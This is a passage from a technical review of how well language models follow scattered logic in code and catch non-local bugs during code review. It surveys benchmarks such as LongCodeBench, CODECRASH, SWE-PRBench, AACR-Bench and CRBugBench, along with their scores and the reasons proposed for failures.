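Letovsky and Soloway's explanation, from their work at Yale, may apply more easily to language models. Their programmers accepted a reason that fitted the nearby code and stopped looking, a mistake that doesn't depend on limited memory. A model could do the same, because it has learned many plausible reasons for a line to be there from a great deal of ordinary code.

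The difference affects which remedies are worth trying. A summary saves a person from remembering or rereading a method, but it may add little for a model that already has the method in its prompt. A description of what the program is supposed to do could help both people and models notice missing code. Even a reader who remembers the whole billing loop can't tell from it that a check is missing, but a use case for closing an account would state that the charges should stop.

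## Following logic through long or tangled code: tests without a review task

When a review agent misses a bug, it may not have opened the right file. Researchers can rule out that explanation by putting all the necessary code in the prompt and asking a question with a known answer. If the model still answers incorrectly, it failed to use code it had been given.

Such questions draw on three abilities. Suppose the prompt contains the whole account service. The model has to find a passage to locate the function that charges customers. It has to relate two passages to notice that `deactivate_account` writes the same `active` field that `permissions_for` reads. It has to simulate the code, including the cache, to work out what `permissions_for` returns at 10:05 for an account deactivated at 10:00. A reviewer needs all three abilities to be sure of the permissions bug, but a benchmark can test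 them separately.

### Finding one function or relating several

*RepoQA* (2024) tests only whether a model can find one function in a long stretch of code. *LONGCODEU* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can relate functions to each other separately from whether it can understand a single one. Its eight tasks, with about 500 examples each, use code from 116 Python repositories created after June 2024, which models were less likely to have seen in training. The prompts contain up to 128,000 tokens (words and word fragments) of code.

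The table gives the scores of GPT-4o, one of the best of the nine models, on five of the tasks. Each score reflects how much of the correct answer the model returned, with deductions for functions it copied inaccurately.

| Task | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Find the lines that change a variable within one function | 87.9 |
| Find the function that fits a description | 86.8 |
| Find the functions that a given function calls | 71.6 |
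| Find the functions that a planned new function would need to call | 48.9 |
| Find functions similar to a given one | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues concluded that relations between functions were the hardest part, and that performance fell sharply once the code exceeded 32,000 tokens. But whether performance fell depended on the model and the task. On finding the functions that a given function calls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 68 with up to 8,000 tokens of code and 10 with more than 64,000, while GPT-4o rose from 65 to 75. GPT-4o's score for finding similar functions did drop, from 73 to 34. However, the researchers let another model choose the five functions that counted as most similar, and a developer might have chosen others.

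A call is also easy to spot, because the calling function contains the name of the function it calls. `deactivate_account` and `charge_customers` don't call each other. Only the rule that inactive customers shouldn't pay connects them, and no LongCodeU task covers a pair like that.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoReasoner*, tested whether models could follow longer chains of calls. They ran the tests of 14 Python projects, recorded which files each test used, and asked seven models, mostly from 2025, to pick out those files from a pool. Even when the pool contained no irrelevant files, DeepSeek-R1 named only 36% of the files that had run, although 95% of the files it named were correct. Wang and colleagues think models recognise direct imports but fail to follow longer chains. Part of the shortfall may come from the set-up, because a 20,000-token prompt may have been too short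 to hold every file in a long chain.

### What happens as the prompt grows

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines effective context length as the longest prompt at which a model still meets a chosen reliability standard on a given kind of task. A model can therefore have a long effective context for finding one fact and a much shorter one for making a change that depends on several files.

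In *LongCodeBench*, Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models answer questions about code and fix bugs at six prompt sizes, from 32,000 to a million tokens. They turned GitHub discussions into 443 multiple-choice questions and put the entire repository in the prompt. They dropped every question that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the code. For the bug fixes, they collected 600 real bugs and gave the model the bug report, the files that needed fixing and a random selection of other files. A fix counted only if it passed the project's tests.

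| Share correct (%) | 32K | 128K | 256K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions | 65.5 | 71.7 | 66.6 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bug fixes | 29 | 15 | 3 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions | 75.2 | 71.7 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, bug fixes | 23 | 22 | 24 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1, questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 72.3 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4.1, bug fixes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions about as well at 256,000 tokens as at 32,000, but it fixed far fewer bugs at the longer length. Each prompt size had its own set of bugs, so the drop may be partly because the longer prompts contained harder ones. Length also can't explain why GPT-4.1 fixed almost nothing even at 32,000 tokens.

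Rando and colleagues grouped questions by prompt length, then split each group in half by the average length of the files. Gemini 2 Flash did better on the half with longer files in five of the six groups. When prompts have similar total lengths, longer files mean fewer files, so the model may do better when code is less spread out. This is only a correlation in one model, and the researchers had expected the opposite result.

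These models are now outdated, and newer ones show much less of the steep decline. Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, extended the benchmark and asked the same 114 questions about Java projects at every prompt size. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 78% of them correctly in multiple-choice form at both 32,000 and a million tokens. When it had to answer in its own words, its score fell modestly, from 64% to 54%, with 30 times as much code.

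Where the code sits in the prompt can matter more. The researchers placed the relevant code at different points in 64,000 tokens of COBOL, an old business language. When answering in its own words, the small model Granite 4 8B got 16% of the questions right with the code at the start, 36% with it in the middle and 62% with it at the end. With Java prompts of the same length, Mistral Medium scored between 65% and 69% wherever the code was.

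Part of the explanation may lie in attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The model gives each earlier token i a relevance score zᵢ, then divides e^(zᵢ) by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all the tokens to get weights that add up to 1. Suppose e^z is 1,000 for one useful token and 1 for every other. The useful token gets half of the total weight among 1,000 other tokens, but only 1% among 99,000. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to retrieve documents from very large prompts to this dilution. Position adds to the problem, because tokens at the beginning and end tend to receive extra weight whether or not they are relevant, which leaves less for the middle (*FocuSFT*, 2026). But low attention may accompany a failure without causing it. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the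 Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes experiments in which redirecting attention within models did not improve their behaviour.

### Copying code and knowing what it does

A model can find and copy a passage of code word for word but still fail to work out what it does. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) showed this by testing both abilities on the same functions. They hid each function among 20 to 80 unrelated ones, at 11 different positions, in prompts of only about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The larger models could copy the function almost perfectly wherever it was. As the function moved towards the middle of the prompt, their median accuracy fell by 2% at copying it but by 53% at predicting its output or input.

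The researchers suspected that even this understated the problem, because a model can often guess what a familiar-looking function returns. They therefore wrote functions with nothing familiar to recognise. Each one fills a list by adding arbitrary numbers to its input or subtracting them, in a shuffled order, much like this:

```python
def scramble(n):
    out = [None] * 4
    out[2] = n + 17
    out[0] = n - 52
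    out[3] = n + 6
    out[1] = n - 9
    return out
```

For n = 60, the answer is [8, 51, 77, 66]. The sums are easy, and with no other code in the prompt, the larger models typically got 86% of such functions right, compared with 55% of the ordinary ones. But when the function was in the middle of a longer prompt, accuracy fell by 93%. This task isolates simulation better than most because each line is simple and independent of the others.

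Štorek and colleagues also tested directly for guessing by deleting lines from the ordinary functions. With one line missing, the code produced the original output 76 percentage points less often when run. Even with half the lines missing, the models lost only 44–60% of their accuracy. They were still predicting the complete function's output, which the remaining code could rarely produce. This resembles the Yale programmers' mistake of settling on a plausible purpose for a line without checking it. It would be a dangerous mistake in code review, where the reviewer has to notice when a familiar-looking function lacks a line.

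In RepoReasoner, Wang and colleagues tested whether models could simulate code across several files. They removed the expected value from a project's own test and asked the model to work it out. DeepSeek-R1 was right on its first attempt 69% of the time when the prompt contained exactly the files that the test used. Its score fell to 65% when they changed the inputs so that it couldn't rely on remembering the published test.

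Newer models simulate code better, at least within a single program. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested four families of models on 400 cases, most of them from programming contests, without letting them run any code. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning mode set to high, correctly predicted 93% of final outputs on short runs and 77% on longer runs of the same programs. In one case, the short run took five passes through a loop and the long one took 1,002. The model got about 65% right when asked for the values of variables during or just after the loop on the longer runs. With reasoning at its minimum, it got 46% of final outputs right on the short runs and no more than 13% of the variable questions.

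The longer inputs also changed the numbers involved and sometimes the path through the code, so length may not explain the whole drop. The benchmark provides little evidence about how models handle logic spread across distant parts of a codebase, since nothing requires them to connect separate files. Few bugs in business software require anyone to follow 1,002 passes through a loop. A model that can't follow a long loop may still be able to follow the cached permissions in the account example, which takes only a few steps.

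### The same tangled programs for models and people

Code can be hard to follow even when it all fits on one screen. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) tested seven models on obfuscated programs, which are deliberately made hard to read without changing what they do. The models got the same tasks that 50 computer science students had attempted in an earlier study. Each task was to predict a function's output for a given input. There were 20 functions, each under 15 lines long and in five versions.

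| Correct predictions (%) | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 40.5 | 63.8 | 45.0 |
| Meaningless names | 38.7 | 64.2 | 44.0 |
| Misleading names | 38.0 | 51.8 | 34.2 |
| Dispatcher | 34.2 | 57.0 | 37.6 |
| Dispatcher and meaningless names | 31.1 | 56.2 | 33.0 |

A dispatcher breaks a function into numbered pieces and uses a variable to decide which piece runs next. With one, the body of `deactivate_account` could look like this:

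```python
step = 2
while step != 0:
    if step == 1:
        account.save()
        step = 0
    elif step == 2:
        account = Account.get(account_id)
        step = 3
    elif step == 3:
        account.active = False
        step = 1
```

The function still does the same three things in the same order, but the reader has to follow `step` from 2 to 3 to 1 to see that. The dispatcher lowered accuracy by about six percentage points for the students and about seven for each of the two models in the table. All seven models did worse on Python functions with more numbered pieces, although the correlation with accuracy was weak (−0.20). Models didn't write longer explanations for the more complicated dispatchers, so the researchers attribute the errors to losing track of the program's state rather than to long-winded reasoning.

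The four reasoning models among the seven tested, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, also tended to fail on the same tasks as the students. Their rank correlations with the students' accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, compared with 0.10 or less for the other three models. The reasoning models' results matched those of beginners and experienced students about equally well.

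Misleading names lowered the students' accuracy by only two points, but lowered that of the two models in the table by 11 or 12. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones (56% against 40%), perhaps because they ignored the names and read the code. Each group had few students, though, so that improvement may be chance. For DeepSeek's model, most of the drop was in JavaScript, where accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, while in Python it fell only from 70% to 65%.

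Le and colleagues also had the models retain an unrelated piece of information while solving a task, which made almost no difference. This supports the suspicion, raised by the experiments on human reviewers, that human-like memory limits don't explain what models miss. But all the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and two of the four reasoning models got only about 5% of the answers right. The study doesn't show whether the largest models of 2026 still share the students' difficulties or are as easily misled by names.

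### Misleading comments and dead code

In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried similar tricks on 17 general-purpose models, many of them much larger. They added distractions to 1,279 questions about short Python programs without changing the programs' results. The models had to predict the output immediately, without working through the steps.

| Distraction | Average drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
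|---|---|
| Misleading comments | 13.5 |
| Print statements with misleading messages | 13.3 |
| Plausible but wrong hints about the result | 11.1 |
| Dead code | 6.5 |
| Meaningless names | 4.6 |
| Conditions rewritten in a roundabout way | 1.6 |

The dead code consisted of branches that could never run, functions that nothing called and unused copies of variables. It did about half as much harm as the misleading comments, even though comments don't affect what a program does. A reader can safely skip a comment but has to read a dead branch before dismissing it. The models relied heavily, though to different degrees, on the ordinary language around the code. Misleading comments lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores by 6–7 points on the two sets of questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 17 points on one set and 34 on the other.

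Working through the steps first made the models more robust but didn't remove the effect. Three dedicated reasoning models resisted most distractions even better, but used two to three times as many tokens. Wrong hints could also make them repeat the same reasoning, and one, QwQ-32B, produced more than 12,000 redundant tokens. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may not show drops of the same size.

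The finding matters for review because a change usually comes with its author's comments and description. A comment above `deactivate_account` such as "ends all access immediately" would have been a plausible but wrong hint about what the reviewer should check.

### The question a reviewer has to think of

Every one of these tests gave the model a question to answer, which helps greatly when logic is scattered. "What does `permissions_for` return five minutes after an administrator deactivates the account?" identifies the right function and the right moment, so a model that answers it correctly has practically found the bug. A reviewer who sees four correct lines in a diff first has to think to ask whether the old permissions are still stored somewhere.

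Maharaj and colleagues removed the four answer options from multiple-choice questions in LongCodeBench. At 32,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 80.5% to 42.5%. For the Java questions, the drop was smaller, from 77% to 61%. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because a model can get about one multiple-choice question in four right by guessing, and another model graded the free-form answers and may have rejected some good ones. Even so, the options seem to have helped the models a good deal in working out what to look for, and a reviewer has neither the options nor the question.

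These tests are therefore more useful for explaining failures than for predicting success. If a model can't work out what a function returns even when given all the code, giving it more files won't fix that. It may still do well as a review agent, though, because an agent can run the function instead of simulating it. A score of 93% shows that a model can follow the code once someone points to it, but not that it would have looked there unprompted.

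A direct comparison would use real non-local bugs and put all the relevant files in the prompt. The same model would review the change in one session and answer a specific question about the bug in another. If it answers correctly but leaves the bug out of its review, it could follow the logic but didn't check for the problem while reviewing. If it fails at both, the code was too hard for it to follow, and a better search tool wouldn't have helped.

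## Adding surrounding code to the prompt: SWE-PRBench and AACR-Bench

Three studies from 2026 tested whether models review real pull requests better when the prompt includes surrounding code. The extra code made reviews worse in one study, made almost no difference in another and helped a little in the third. Adding it should help if models miss non-local bugs because they never saw the other code, which is the simplest explanation.

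### The same pull request in three prompts

For *SWE-PRBench*, independent researcher Deepak Kumar gave eight models the same 100 pull requests, each in three fixed prompts. The diff prompt contained the title, the description, a short model-written summary of the changes and the diff. The file prompt added code from the changed files, mainly the functions around the changed lines. The full prompt also added an outline of related tests. The prompts were about 2,000, 2,200 and 2,500 tokens long, and the models couldn't open any other files.

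The answer key consisted of comments by human reviewers. Kumar sorted the pull requests by where the evidence for a problem was supposed to be.

| Type | Where the evidence lies | Pull requests tested |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | In the changed lines | 40 |
| Contextual | In unchanged code in the same file | 40 |
| Latent | In files that import or depend on the changed ones | 20 |

With the diff prompt, the models detected 21–31% of the issues that humans had raised, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 15–31%). All eight models scored lower with the full prompt than with the diff prompt, and most of the drop already appeared with the file prompt. Kumar had expected the file prompt to help with contextual issues and the full prompt to make latent ones detectable, but detection fell most for contextual issues.

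| Score | Diff prompt | File prompt | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, contextual | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, latent | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V3, direct | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3, contextual | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek V3, latent | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Kumar recommended giving reviewers only the diff.

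### Is attention to blame?

Kumar attributes the result to irrelevant tokens diluting the models' attention. Kumar ruled out poor selection of code as the cause because the prompt-building software chose code by following the program's structure.

The extra length alone can't have had much effect, as Kumar acknowledges. If one useful token has 1,000 times the weight of any other, it gets 33% of the attention among 2,000 other tokens and 29% among 2,500. To have a larger effect, the added code would have to compete unusually strongly with the changed lines for attention. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well on direct issues with the file prompt as with the diff prompt, and it should have done worse if the added code drew attention away from the changed lines. The study didn't measure attention.

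Poor selection of the surrounding code is still a plausible explanation. The code from the changed files predated the change, so a model could see an old function next to a diff that rewrote part of it. The prompts had room for only 100–300 tokens of code from related files, and for Python the software found those files by following imports. In the account example, the permission lookup and the billing loop both use the `Account` class, but neither needs to import the file that contains `deactivate_account`, so the full prompt could easily leave out both the lookup and the loop. Even the diff covered at most four files, while the median pull request in the benchmark changes six.

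The score also mixes several things:

s = 0.40r + 0.25p + 0.15a + 0.10q + 0.05e − 0.25h − 0.15ρ − 0.10φ

Here r is recall, p is precision, a is how closely the matched comments agree in meaning, q is how actionable the comments are, and e is the share of comments that match a human one. The penalties are for fabricated claims (h), repetition (ρ), and too many plausible but unmatched comments (φ). The result can't go below 0 or above 1.

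Suppose a model makes five comments, of which one matches a human comment, three are plausible and one is fabricated. If one of the plausible comments becomes a fabrication, h rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the score falls by 0.05, even though the model has found as many issues as before. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score fell by a similar amount, 0.055, between the diff prompt and the file prompt. Kumar saw more fabrication with the full prompt, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 0.22 to 0.10 on contextual issues, since almost half the comments would have had to become fabrications.

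The three types are also doubtful, because they depend on where the human reviewer put the comment. A reviewer who realised that `deactivate_account` leaves old permissions in the cache would probably attach the comment to the changed line `account.active = False`, so the issue would count as direct. With only the diff prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher on contextual issues than on direct ones, which is odd if contextual issues require code that the prompt didn't contain.

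The drop on contextual issues is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from 40 pull requests, and the roughly flat scores on latent issues come from 20. None of the eight models is current, and some were already old when Kumar tested them. *Adversarial Review* (2026) later used the benchmark to test review agents and reported an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.495 for a single reviewer. That score requires a recall of at least about 33%, the value if precision were perfect. This is slightly above the best of Kumar's eight models, but the scores aren't comparable with Kumar's.

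### What the search brought back

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a fuller answer key for 200 pull requests in ten programming languages. It starts with 391 problems that human reviewers had raised. Six language models then reviewed the same changes, and 80 software engineers checked the models' comments. Two engineers judged each comment independently, and a core team of six settled disagreements. This added 1,114 valid comments, for a total of 1,505.

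The engineers also recorded how much a reviewer would need to see to make each comment. For 754 comments, the block of changed lines was enough. Another 518 required the rest of the file, and 233 required something from elsewhere in the repository or from the pull request's title and description. These labels are more useful than Kumar's because people judged what a reader needed to know. But the key still omits any bug that the original reviewers and all six models overlooked, so it can't be used to measure the blind spots they share. Fewer than half of the comments concern code defects, and 626 are about maintainability and readability.

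Five of the six models then took the test, reviewing one block of changed lines at a time, always with the pull request's title and description. One set-up gave them no other code. Two others each added three passages from the repository, found by keyword search in one and by embedding search in the other. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the change and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the change's.

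| Recall on the 233 repository-level comments (%) | No added code | Keyword search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42.9 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6 | 38.6 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.9 | 34.3 | 33.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 17.6 | 19.3 | 18.5 |

Search never changed the result by more than nine comments. All five models did better on comments that needed only the changed lines, finding 31–51% of them without added code.

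GPT-5.2 found 43% of the repository-level comments without seeing any other code. The title and description may have been enough for some of them. A model can also raise the right concern without knowing whether it applies. For example, in one review that the researchers judged correct, Claude advised checking that a translation key matched the one in the other language files.

Zhang and colleagues report a much larger effect for Claude, with keyword search cutting its F1 score from 14.5% to 10.0%, but this looks like a labelling error. Their breakdown by comment type implies that Claude's overall recall with keyword search was 43.6%, but the main results list that figure under GPT-5.2 and a lower one under Claude. All five models' keyword search results seem to be listed under the wrong names. With the names corrected, keyword search changes no model's F1 by more than 0.7 percentage points.

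The retrieved passages help explain why search made so little difference. A change to Nextcloud, a file-sharing program, began using `IConfig`, and Claude warned that the file might not import it. The top of the same file would have shown whether it did, but keyword search returned a plural rule from a translation file, the fragment `function()`, and the number 33319. Embedding search made subtler mistakes. For a change to code that handled Google Pay through one payment company, it fetched code that handled Google Pay through another. That code was on the right subject but didn't show whether Claude was right to complain about an unnecessary copy.

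Keyword search can also miss relevant code when people ask for a change in plain language. In *SWE-Edit* (2026), keyword search retrieved 53.7% of the lines that needed editing, while a language model that read the code and chose passages retrieved 93.8%. A search based on `deactivate_account` could easily fill all three places with functions such as `reactivate_account` and leave out the billing loop.

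### Letting the model search for itself

Zhang and colleagues also ran the five models as review agents, using the program Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much more selective. Its precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, but its recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%. Its F1 score improved slightly, from 14.5% to 16.1%, with the clearest gains in Go, Java and C. The other four models' F1 scores fell by 3–9 percentage points.

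The agents didn't have the same trouble with distant code. DeepSeek's agent found 4% of the comments that needed only the changed lines and 8% of those that needed the wider repository. For Claude's agent, the figures were 12% and 14%. These figures are only rough, because Claude's recall on every type of comment is higher than its overall recall of 10.1%, which is impossible if both cover the same comments. DeepSeek's agent also found far fewer repository-level comments than DeepSeek did with no added code, 8% compared with 37%.

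The instructions may account for much of this. The researchers told the agents to report only problems they were certain about and to leave out general concerns about code quality, while the fixed prompt asked for comments on maintainability and readability, which make up more than 40% of the answer key. An agent that followed its instructions was bound to have lower recall. If readability comments more often need only the changed lines, the instructions could also explain why the agents did relatively well on distant code.

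One of the agent's successes involved a rule repeated in several places. A change stopped several types of message from sending their ID to a server, and Claude noticed that one type still sent it. The researchers present another of its comments as an error, but it looks correct. Claude objected to a condition that used Python's `find` to check whether a string contained "cha". If "cha" is missing, `find` returns −1, which Python treats as true, so the condition holds for almost any input. Some of the agent's supposed false alarms may be real problems.

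### Chosen code and random code in 1,438 Go reviews

Neither benchmark compared carefully chosen code with the same amount of random code. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using 1,438 review comments from projects written in Go. DeepSeek-V3 listed all the problems it saw in a small block of changed lines, and a second model then edited the code in response to each listed problem. A review succeeded if at least one edit exactly matched the human author's revision. Even the original human comments passed this strict test only 36.1% of the time.

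| Code added to the prompt | Average lines added | Successful reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.8 |
| Random code from files in the same commit | 149 | 23.0 |
| The function around the change | 67 | 23.6 |
| Definitions and uses of names in the changed lines | 81 | 23.7 |
| Similar code from files in the same commit | 83 | 24.0 |
| Surrounding function and similar code | 149 | 25.6 |
| All three kinds of chosen code | 216 | 24.9 |

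The best combination gained 3.8 percentage points over no added code, while random code of the same length gained 1.2. The random code came from files that the author had changed at the same time, so it was still somewhat relevant. Models also made more comments when given added code, which gave them more chances to succeed. They averaged 3.1 comments without added code, 3.9 with random code and 4.1 with the best combination. Careful selection therefore added about 2.5 points, or slightly less if the extra comments helped.

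Adding the third kind of chosen code lowered the result by 0.7 points. That loss may not mean much, because the same addition raised the result by 0.3 points with simpler instructions.

In a successful case from Knative, a system for running cloud software, a change added a function that deleted builds through an outdated version of an interface. Without other code in the prompt, the model suggested checking that the build existed before deleting it. When the prompt included a similar function from another file that used the newer version, the model recommended switching, as the human reviewer had.

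The model sometimes missed a problem when the prompt included more code. In a change to Kiali, a monitoring tool, a line passed "http" where it should have passed "tls". The model flagged this when it had the surrounding function and similar code, but not when it also had definitions and uses. In Dolt, a database, the new code no longer checked for an error. The model made that its top comment when it had only the changed lines. With the best combination of added code, it wrote four comments that only justified the change, much as the experienced programmer in the Yale study found a plausible reason for the code and overlooked the problem.

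Sun and colleagues got their best result, 28.0%, by combining comments from reviews with and without added code. After they removed redundant comments, the combination succeeded in 403 cases on average, compared with 353 for two reviews without added code, so the gain came not only from a second attempt. For code review tools, running both kinds of review is an easy precaution against added code that leads the model to dismiss a bug. However, the study used one model and one programming language, and many of the human comments concerned names or style, so it provides less evidence about non-local bugs than its size suggests.

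### When extra code helps and when it harms

Added code is most useful when it supplies one missing fact. *VULPO* (2025) describes a Linux kernel function that used the result of a call without checking that the call had returned anything. The small model Qwen3-4B labeled the function safe when given only its code. When also given the code of the called functions, which showed that the call might return nothing if memory ran out, it identified the missing check. Similarly, according to *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), Anthropic gave its review agents wider access to repositories after finding that they needed it to detect a critical bug.

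Adding directly connected code can also reduce accuracy. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca et al., 2026) tested whether four models could tell if functions from real projects were vulnerable. Adding the functions that each tested function called reduced GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy from 73.8% to 54.0%. Adding its callers made almost no difference to that model's accuracy, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 97–99% throughout.

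But every function in that test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. GPT-4.1 Mini may have mistaken something in the extra code for evidence of safety, or the extra code may have made it less likely to flag any function. Claude may have identified the flaws, or it may flag almost everything. The accuracy figures can't distinguish these possibilities without results on safe functions.

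One remedy is to filter the code before it reaches the reviewer. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) proposes having a model summarise what each connected function means for security and select the relevant summaries. This could remove distractions, but the filter would have to keep the billing loop as relevant before anyone had noticed the billing bug.

Researchers could distinguish poor context selection from poor attention by taking confirmed non-local bugs, identifying the distant lines needed to recognise each one, and giving the same reviewer five prompts.

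| Prompt | Code added to the diff |
|---|---|
| Diff only | None |
| Exact | Only the necessary distant lines |
| Mixed | The necessary lines among unrelated code |
| Unrelated | Only unrelated code, as long as in the mixed prompt |
| Retrieved | Whatever a search returns, up to the same length |

Suppose recall is 15% with the diff only, 60% with the exact prompt, 50% with the mixed prompt and 20% with the retrieved prompt. Unrelated code lowers recall by 10 points and poor selection lowers it by another 30, so a better search would help more than a shorter prompt. If recall were only 20% with the exact prompt, the reviewer would be failing to use the right code even with no unrelated code present. The unrelated prompt would show whether extra code changes the reviewer's behaviour even when none of it is useful.

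Other experiments have already used parts of this design. Sun and colleagues' random code served much the same purpose as the unrelated prompt. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave coding agents the correct location in the code and varied only how it was presented. A review experiment would also need identical instructions for every prompt, a fixed limit on comments, several runs, and a repaired version of each change to count false alarms.

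Placing `charge_customers` alone beside `deactivate_account` in the exact prompt unavoidably gives the model a hint that billing matters. Some of the difference in results between the exact and mixed prompts would come from losing that hint. Researchers could estimate how much by adding a note to the mixed prompt that points to the billing loop without saying what is wrong with it.

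## Review agents tested on 1,800 confirmed bugs: CRBugBench

A review agent can open any file in the repository, so nobody has to decide in advance which distant code it will need. CRBugBench, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, tests how well such agents find bugs that developers confirmed and fixed. It has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private repositories at one large company. The results also give an estimate of how much harder a bug is to find when the diff alone doesn't reveal it.

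### Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge. Yang and colleagues started with 1.4 million review threads, removed bot comments and comments the author had rejected, and sampled up to 90 threads per project. A language model then picked out the threads about bugs rather than style, naming or missing tests. The agent reviews the code as it stood when the human commented.

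The other half of the bugs got past the human reviewers. Someone reported each one later, and another pull request fixed it. To find out where the bug came from, the researchers used a standard procedure called SZZ:

1. Take the old lines that the fix modified or deleted.
2. Run `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last touched each line.
3. Match those commits to their pull requests, and choose the one responsible for the most lines.

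Suppose a developer fixes the stale permissions by changing `account.save()` in `deactivate_account` to `account.save(clear_cache=True)`. The old line came from the pull request that added the function, so the procedure correctly traces the bug to that pull request. If the developer had inserted a new line instead, the procedure would have no old line to trace. Bugs that consist of a missing check are therefore probably underrepresented in this half of the benchmark.

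The procedure can also wrongly trace a bug to a change that only tidied up a line, so the researchers had a model check the links. Before that check, they kept only the 12 links per project in which a single pull request accounted for the largest share of the lines. This filter makes the labels cleaner, but it favours bugs with one clear origin over bugs whose fix touches code from several old changes.

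Of 40 CRBugBench bugs inspected by hand, 37 were concrete defects that a reviewer could have detected with the context available. Each agent received the repository without its later history, along with the pull request's title and description, and wasn't told whether the change contained a bug. Three language models then voted on whether any of the agent's findings matched the known bug.

### Five months of progress

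The table shows results for seven of the ten models on the open-source tasks. The last three columns average the two halves.

| Model | Recall@5, caught before merge (%) | Recall@5, found after merge (%) | Recall@5, average (%) | Recall@1, average (%) | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6 | 64.2 | 71.9 | 42.3 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0 | 46.6 | 58.3 | 38.8 | 2.8 |
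| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6 | 49.0 | 57.3 | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9 | 47.8 | 55.9 | 36.8 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1 | 36.4 | 47.7 | 36.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7 | 33.4 | 44.1 | 29.9 | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 25.3 | 2.9 |

Between February and July 2026, recall@5 rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5. Recall@1 rose much less, from 36.2% to 42.3%, so most of the progress comes from bugs that Opus 5 ranked second to fifth. Opus 4.6 made only about two findings per review and usually left more than half of its five places empty, while Opus 5 made about six. A developer who reads all five comments still benefits, but the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, so we can't tell from it how much time developers would waste reading the longer lists.

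All the models did worse on the half of the bugs that were found after the merge, which human reviewers had missed. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of these. The reviewers had, by definition, caught all of the other half, so together with Opus 5 they would have caught 82.1% of the bugs.

### How much it helps when the bug is visible in the diff

Yang and colleagues had a language model label each bug as visible in the diff or not. A bug counts as not visible if confirming it requires knowing the project, checking other files or running the program. This category is broader than scattered logic, since a bug can require knowledge of an outside library without involving two distant places in the program.

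Comparing the raw detection rates could be misleading, because non-local bugs might also tend to occur in larger changes or be less severe. The researchers therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how each property is related to detection while holding the others constant. In shortened form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ · visible + b₂ · size + b₃ · kinds + …

Here p is the probability that a review finds the bug, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. "Visible" is 1 for a diff-visible bug and 0 otherwise, "size" is the length of the diff, and "kinds" is the number of different kinds of change it contains. The remaining terms include the model, the programming language, the size of the repository and the severity of the bug. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor that multiplies the odds when the corresponding property increases by one unit.

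The odds ratio for visibility is 2.621 (p < 0.001). If an agent has a 50% chance of finding a non-local bug, it would have about a 72% chance of finding an otherwise similar diff-visible bug. The same ratio would raise a 30% chance to 53%, and an 80% chance to 91%.

| Property | Odds ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Bug visible in the diff | 2.621 | 72% |
| Bug of high or critical severity | 1.906 | 66% |
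| One more kind of change in the pull request, such as tests or build files | 0.795 | 44% |
| Diff one standard deviation longer, on a logarithmic scale | 0.591 | 37% |
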